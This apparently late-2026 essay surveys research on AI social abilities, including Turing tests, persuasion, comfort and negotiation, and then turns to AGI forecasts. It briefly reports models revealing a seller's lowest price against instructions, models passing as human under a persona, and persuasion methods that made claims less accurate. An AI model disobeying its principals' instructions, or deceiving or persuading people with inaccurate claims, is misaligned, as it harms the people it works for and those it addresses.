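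The characters in this test go wherever they are told and never act on their own. A more convincing test would have a model help real people with a shared task, without anyone asking it what they know or feel. Suppose the grandmother's train to Lisbon is canceled. In one version she has already read the message about it, and in the other her phone is off. A good assistant would try to reach her only in the second. Researchers could run hundreds of such pairs, changing only one fact about what a person knows, wants or feels, and compare the model with human assistants. If the model's actions changed with that fact as reliably as the human assistants' did, and didn't change with the names or the setting, it would be hard to argue that the model had only learned to pass tests.

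## Talking, persuading, comforting and negotiating

Most theory-of-mind tests measure how well a model understands characters in a story. Researchers have now also tested models in conversation with thousands of real people, who can answer back, lose patience and notice when something sounds wrong. These studies examine whether models can pass as human, change people's minds, comfort them and negotiate with them. Models do very well in short written exchanges with strangers. There is much less evidence about lasting relationships, groups, and situations where someone must earn trust or take responsibility.

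### Passing as human

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 games played by 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the person.

The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied background, such as recent news. A second prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later study with 205 online workers used the persona in 15-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

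| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

A score of 50 percent means interrogators can't tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored higher, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't all just guessing.

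With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. Judging how you will come across to a stranger is a social skill, and the researchers did part of that work for GPT-4.5 by telling it to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The human players got no such instruction, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had.

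Interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. They were most often right when they judged a player to be human because it didn't know something. Turing had similarly expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to seem human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

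Extra time didn't help the interrogators much. Online workers took Llama 3.1 for the human in 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the longer ones, but the longer games had new interrogators, who may have had better luck. Using a less common language didn't help either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, in which the researchers expected the language and culture to cause the model problems. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

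Models are worse at passing as human when people can hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers of English to be human 87 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the best artificial voice. The test covered older systems such as GPT-4o, so the gap may be smaller now.

Imitating a particular person is also harder than imitating people in general. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), models imitated a volunteer whose private messages went back ten years. Five strangers found some of the models' replies at least as plausible as the real ones, but seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a similar system to imitate one member of their team in live chats with friends and colleagues. The friends chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over another friend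 doing an impression in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned obvious questions, such as what birthday present one had given the other, so friends would probably be harder to fool without those rules.

### Changing people's minds

Early studies disagreed about whether models or people were more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to context. In one of the best-known studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or each other for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation.

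With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that someone would move toward its side by 81 percent, compared with an ordinary human opponent. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64 percent of the time (1.81 / 2.81) when the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the details, the increase was 22 percent and could have been due to chance. People who received the details did no better than people who didn't.

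In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* fixed an error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with details about its listener and GPT-4 without them. The difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07 rather than 0.04), so the details may not have been what made GPT-4 persuasive, and the result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could adapt an argument to its listener.

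The human debaters in that study also had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders a bonus for steering quiz takers toward a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still steered quiz takers more successfully than the humans did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited experts, including four world debating champions. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Almost 7,000 people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after conversations, most of them about British policy. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed their ratings, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

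| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | About 13 points |

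The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Speed was the AI's main advantage. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the team held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, so line for line the models argue about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment slowed people down somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. Still, a campaign that wants to send a million messages won't limit its software to human length and speed.

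The results also held with real money. Eighteen professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser than after an unrelated chat, and about 21 pence more after talking to Claude.

Most of the evidence suggests that the models did not understand their listeners better than the human persuaders did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people changed their views. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with 76,977 participants and 19 models, reached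 a similar conclusion. It found that extra training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive and a better prompt up to 27 percent, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Success at persuasion is therefore good evidence that a model can produce relevant claims quickly, but weak evidence of social understanding.

Claims can persuade people without being true. In the 2025 project, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how much people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so accuracy depends heavily on who builds and instructs the model.

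Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The persuaders were all strangers, and the team points out that the AI's lead might not hold against a family doctor, or against a friend, who can raise the subject again later.

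### Giving comfort

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare AI and human written replies to someone's personal experience. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and even when the raters knew which replies were the AI's.

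The raters were onlookers, though, not the people in trouble. Crisis responders are also trained mostly for live conversations with people who may be panicking, and writing a single paragraph uses little of that training.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of people receiving empathy. In three, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Each time, they chose whether to hear from a person or an AI, and later rated the reply.

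| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a person | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online workers | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.9 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.8 |
| 195 students | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62% | 0.2 |
| 148 online workers, on their own lives | Online workers | 58% | 0.3 |

People preferred to hear from a person but rated the AI's replies higher on a seven-point scale. The AI's lead was much smaller when skilled writers wrote the human replies. The ratings are a little hard to interpret because people chose the source each time, so the AI may have received the situations in which they were happiest to hear from an AI.

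*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only the stated author, telling some participants that it was a person. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The replies lost some of their value if participants suspected that the supposed person had used AI. Some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

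The labels had the most effect on replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense. If a friend writes "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you all day," the message matters mainly because the friend really has been, whereas a tip on filling in a tax form is equally useful from anyone.

Evidence from other kinds of conversation partly fits this explanation. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who believed they had argued with an AI moved further toward its side, although this correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the shift. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Moral advice seems closer to comfort. In the experiments behind *A moral Turing test*, people were less likely to agree with a moral or practical judgment if they believed it came from an AI, regardless of who wrote it.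 In especially hard moral cases, however, they favored the AI's justifications.

### Bargaining and group decisions

In a negotiation, giving people what they ask for can be a mistake. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the middle of the bargaining range was $230,000, so the buyer's limit was $235,000. Any price between the two limits makes the buyer and seller $10,000 better off in total.

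People settled at about $230,000, which gave each side $5,000. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, ended up at $225,000 whichever side they played, which gives the buyer the whole $10,000 and the seller nothing. They would still get full marks if scored only on the two sides' total gain, which is $10,000 at either price. Some of the models playing the seller also revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

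*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that judging group bargaining by outcomes alone could make some models look like substitutes for human negotiators, even though people also seem to follow unwritten rules of fairness. As *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes the difference, groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total, but the models made modest proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

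That caution can be a weakness against a determined opponent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews experiments between people and models, and reports that people could exploit the models through persistence and manipulative prompts. The models also conceded trades when a person would have held out. Most of the models in this research were small or are now out of date, so the finding may not apply to the best models of late 2026. Still, a model trained to be agreeable is at a clear disadvantage when haggling.

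The same review describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people, who could have an AI advise them or negotiate in their place. They got better results when the AI negotiated for them, but they preferred the adviser because it left them in control. This preference isn't necessarily irrational, since they are the ones who have to live with the outcome.

Models have had more success as mediators. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects the private opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement they might all accept. According to the review, participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and their groups moved closer to agreement. Drafting a fair summary is a large part of mediation, but a mediator in a long family dispute also has to get people to come back after a bad meeting.

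Few experiments last long enough to test anything like that. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave a therapy chatbot called Therabot to adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, the symptoms of those with depression fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that the chatbot was better than no treatment but doesn't show how it compares with a therapist. Another four-week trial that year, by Cathy Fang and colleagues, followed 981 people and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier by the end. It didn't compare the chatbot with human companions either, and lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

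### Skill or standing

Some of the remaining human advantages are in skill. An artificial voice may sound wrong or an automated negotiator may give in too soon, and a better model could fix these problems. Other advantages exist because people will accept some things from a person but not from a machine, however good its words are. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 transplant patients and their supporters presumed that empathy was uniquely human, which better wording alone would not change.

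*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that people's attitudes toward AI could change, as attitudes toward animals can, and that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. Therapy, for example, can help someone who distrusts therapists, although support can't help people who refuse it.

Wenger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that separated skill from standing in single written messages of comfort. People wrote about a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that could be true or false. The AI's replies scored higher on every measure, which showed its advantage in skill. Replies labeled as human also scored higher on every measure, which showed the standing people gain from being seen as human.

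Nobody seems to have done the same for a relationship. Suppose that people who have lost their jobs exchange messages with a supporter every few days for three months. In a quarter of the cases a person writes and the job seeker knows it, and in another quarter an AI writes and the job seeker knows it. In the other two quarters, the label is false. The AI keeps notes, so that it doesn't forget last week's interview. At the end, researchers measure how the job seekers are doing, whether they acted on the advice, and whether they told their supporter about setbacks. If people really are better at this, the results on a 100-point scale might look like one of these rows:

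| Source of the advantage | Person writes, true label | AI writes, true label | AI writes, human label | Person writes, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Standing | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The first two columns are identical in both rows, so an experiment with only honest labels can't settle the question. With false labels, participants would have to agree beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about who was writing, and learn the truth afterward. Researchers would also need to ask participants what they had come to believe, since they could grow suspicious over three months, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that suspicion alone would lower the scores.

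If the advantage turned out to come from standing, the reason would still matter. The penalty for an AI label might shrink from the first month to the third, which would suggest that people had merely been unused to machines. If it didn't shrink, the job seekers might be missing something real, such as a supporter who gives up an evening for them and would be ashamed to let them down. A fifth group could test part of this. An AI would write the messages, and a named person would read each one before it was sent and take responsibility for it. The job seekers would know about this arrangement. If it worked as well as a human writer, that would suggest they wanted someone to answer for the advice and didn't much mind who wrote it.

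## What today's gaps say about the future of general intelligence

A human advantage today is a poor guide to the next decade unless we know what causes it. Robots have too few recordings of movement to learn from, but developers can pay for more. Language models don't keep what they learn, partly because companies choose to freeze their weights. Some job seekers want a supporter to give up an evening for them, which a better model still couldn't do. Test scores show only that people are ahead in each case, even though one of these advantages might be gone in a year and another might last forever.

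### The argument from the record

People who expect the gaps to close point out that earlier ones closed quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 it could barely solve a problem from a high school contest. Models won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI settled the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November, during ten days of results that VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes. The gap on ARC-AGI-3's games lasted from March to November.

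Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics accept each AI achievement once it has happened and promise to reconsider after the next one. He writes that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved problems of that kind.

This record is strong evidence against the argument that machines will never do a task because they have always failed at it. It is weaker evidence about tasks unlike the ones machines have learned to do.

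### The argument from selection

A test needs some way to mark the answers, so researchers mostly build tests where progress is easy to measure. Developers can train on the same kinds of task. For example, a computer might be able to mark 40 of 100 things people can do. If machines mastered 36 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60, they would pass 90 percent of the published tests but have mastered only 42 percent of the tasks.

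Measurement is also becoming harder where it used to be easy. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) emphasize this difficulty as much as the rapid improvement.

Selection can also exaggerate the gaps. Hardly anyone publishes a new test that machines already pass, so a list of what machines can't do consists of tasks that people chose because machines were failing at them at the time. Some of those failures have shallow causes, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning.

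The best way to check whether models are improving on more than public tests is to look at tasks that nobody designed as a target for developers. The few results are mixed. On Epoch AI's own office work, Anthropic's models improved sharply within about a month, but OpenAI's showed no such improvement. The Anthropic result is hard to explain if models are improving only on public tests. Over two years, models' judgments of written stories moved only slightly closer to people's.

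### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, including several for a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
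| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
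| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's forecasts for the two tests were above the average but still far too low. Todd had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

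Part of the trouble was that people misread small numbers. A score that rises from 2 to 4 percent has doubled, even though the change looks small, and three more doublings would bring it to 32 percent.

Some forecasts underestimated AI progress, but others did not. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in total revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent. Those forecasters' only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and models reached 82 percent.

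Famous predictions have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that grades what it considers the loudest forecasts, counts one success among five settled cases. The failures include claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists older failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would do any work a person could do, and in 1988 Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by about 2010. A collection of failures can't be used to calculate a success rate, but it shows that confident experts have been wrong by decades.

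The two kinds of forecasting error fit the argument from selection rather well. Forecasters have recently expected machines' test scores to rise more slowly than they did. The well-publicized predictions that failed were mostly that machines would replace people at whole jobs or match them at everything.

Almost everyone has also been overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of the respondents could be right.

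### What the dates refer to

Forecasts for "AGI" now run from next year to the middle of the century. On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg. Legg uses that term for an agent that can do the mental tasks expected of a typical person. Hassabis, another co-founder, sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which would test whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

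Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind in the autumn and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay on Moravec's paradox and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave his estimates in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

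The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that did this in 495 of 500 such occupations would not qualify as AGI.

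| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | Best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | More capable than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | More capable than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
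| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | Median 2050 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because a machine might be able to do anything an ordinary person can do at a desk by 2028 while many jobs remain unautomated in 2039. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, would need a separate forecast.

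Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Patel's milestone is harder than the panel's in one important respect, since its benchmark is the best expert in a field rather than someone at the 90th percentile, yet he expects it about 20 years sooner. The cost limit can't explain much of that gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo also gave very different odds for the same event.

The panel's experts put the chance of reaching AGI before 2100 at 80 percent, and their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Their estimates therefore give roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80 percent, so the date with even odds would be in the late 2050s.

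In April and May, before the summer and autumn results, the panel's experts expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by about 2030. November's leading models can probably already complete tasks of about ten hours at that reliability.

Other forecasters have changed their dates a lot in a few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI *researcher*, a harder milestone,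 in 2027. They may be right, but a date that moves this much shouldn't be relied on to the nearest year.

### Remaining gaps close together

The November change came mainly from one piece of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. If the speedup continues, machines might soon fix their own weaknesses in memory, judgment and movement, and their uneven abilities today would be little help in predicting the future.

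A team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively guessed AI's help explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

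Even if each new generation of AI actually doubles the speed of research, progress won't necessarily accelerate. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last because the easy ideas run out. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the third takes 6.75. At that rate, any number of generations would fit within 48 months, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed progress. But if each generation needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down.

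Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Erdil's estimate is low because he doubts that better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and data, can keep the cycle going for long. Lifland and colleagues think it probably can, although less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model assigned a probability of under 4 percent to the acceleration they now infer.

Faster research would also have to improve the abilities that are hard to measure. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a critic, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without cheating. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that improvements tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's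 language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Reasoning models began with high school mathematics and simple code.

Patel concedes that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel forecasts that AI will compress progress equal to that from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and that general competence will come with it. So far, models have usually become more generally competent as they advanced, with the exception of their slow progress on written stories.

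### The jagged profile persists while its peaks rise

The second future requires only that machines keep improving as they did in 2026, fastest on tasks where a computer can mark the answers. Speeding up AI research may then widen these gaps, because automated researchers would also make the most progress on whatever they could measure.

A widening gap between a machine's abilities doesn't guarantee that people stay ahead in anything. Suppose a machine starts at level 1 in both checkable and open-ended work, and a person is at level 3 in both. If the machine's checkable ability doubles every four months and its open-ended ability every twelve, then after two years it is at level 64 in checkable work and level 4 in open-ended work. The gap between its abilities has widened, but it has overtaken the person in both. People keep an advantage only if the machine's slower abilities stop improving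 or level off below human level, and nobody has shown that they do.

Very high ability in one area might also be less useful than it sounds. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) tells a story in which AI becomes reliably superhuman at mathematics and the number of results explodes at first, but mathematical progress then stalls. Litt doesn't predict this outcome, but the unreadable proofs of October make it easier to imagine.

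### People and machines stay complementary

In the third future, people and machines keep different strengths and do better together than either does alone. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI helps people, because the team has to outperform the better of its two members; otherwise, the weaker member would be unnecessary.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever side was better by itself. Teams did worst at making decisions. They did better at creating things such as text, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

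Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was stronger. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Presumably people have to be good at a task themselves to notice when the AI gets it wrong, and the people judging reviews did little better than guessing.

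As an AI improves, a person has a harder time improving on its answers. Suppose that a person and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions, their mistakes are independent, and both are right 80 percent of the time. They disagree on 32 percent of the questions, and a team that always knew whom to trust would be right on 96 percent. If the AI improves to 95 percent, the person is right and the AI wrong on only 4 percent of the questions, while the AI is right and the person wrong on 19 percent. If the person overrules the AI in a random half of their disagreements, the team is right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the AI alone.

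The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used systems much weaker than today's. The newer evidence is scattered. AppSci-Bench suggests that a capable person can still add a lot to a model's work on a project. People may add less in short exchanges, since Zhu and colleagues' participants got better deals when the AI negotiated without them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the best forecasts will come from combining superforecasters with AI, though Good Judgment earns its money from superforecasters' work.

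A partnership can also be temporary. In 2005 two amateur chess players with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any team of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Mathematics may be at an earlier stage of the same process. VentureBeat reports that people still chose the questions behind November's results, suggested the first strategies and had to interpret the output.

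Complementary roles for humans and machines are more likely to last where the human's role doesn't depend on skill. If people want a human to be accountable for a medical decision, the doctor keeps a role even when the machine is better at the diagnosis.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid technical progress and slow social change. They wrote the essay to launch STABL, a nonprofit research group, and set out four theses:

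- Advanced AI is a transformative technology with many uses and could benefit society broadly.
- The speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will.
- Institutions, meaning the established ways of organizing knowledge, work and government, keep society stable but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defenses against the risks of AI, and aligning models is only one of them. The most neglected is resilience.

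The "quadrant" belongs to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. The people Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinists believe in AI's power but ignore the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove them all. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that assumption. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously and think too few others do.

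Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years, whatever a computer discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic about the trials, but they want to know what prevents faster and more efficient testing, including tests on simulated patients or organs, and how regulators would have to change.

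Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think most evaluations test for it with the wrong tasks, ones that are easy to mark. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they let leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is right because the results may be out of date within months.

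The economic record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's second thesis. AI test scores rose much faster than forecasters expected, while total output and employment barely changed. They had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that even electricity and the internet are normal technologies, so they did not expect AI's effects to stay small.

Slow adoption, however, is poor evidence about general intelligence. A machine could have every ability on the Hendrycks list and still have to wait for a drug trial, just as a brilliant chemist does. In their case, only the chasm concerns ability. Differences could widen even if machines passed people on both sides of it, so the rejected papers matter more than the trend. They show open-ended work that was still below a professional standard.

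### What to watch through 2028

An observation helps us judge which future is coming only if it is more likely in some futures than in others. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, would expect the same, so seeing these abilities would hardly change anyone's view of which forecast is right.

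Reviews of agents' research would be more informative. Suppose their papers have an 80 percent chance of being accepted by the end of 2028 if the gaps are closing together, and a 20 percent chance if the jagged profile persists. If the papers are accepted, someone who began with even odds should move to four to one in favor of the gaps closing together. These percentages are invented, but anyone with a firm opinion could write down their own now.

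| Observation by the end of 2028 | Future it favors |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who don't know the author accept agents' open-ended research as often as people's | Gaps close together |
| Several companies show outside evaluators, without redactions, that AI's contribution to research speed keeps growing | Gaps close together |
| Social judgment and work in unfamiliar homes improve as fast as mathematics did | Gaps close together |
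| Models keep solving famous problems, but employers still have to check nearly every long assignment | Jagged profile persists |
| New abilities appear mainly where someone has built an automatic marker | Jagged profile persists |
| In new experiments, teams beat the AI alone even where the AI alone beats the person | People and machines stay complementary |
| The benefit of adding a person stays the same through several generations of models | People and machines stay complementary |

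One of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. This forecast would test the memory gap directly. An agent that fell from 20 failures in 100 tasks to 10 this way would have learned on the job, as a new employee does. For a fair test, the later tasks would have to be as hard as the earlier ones, and a copy of the agent without the month's experience should attempt them too.
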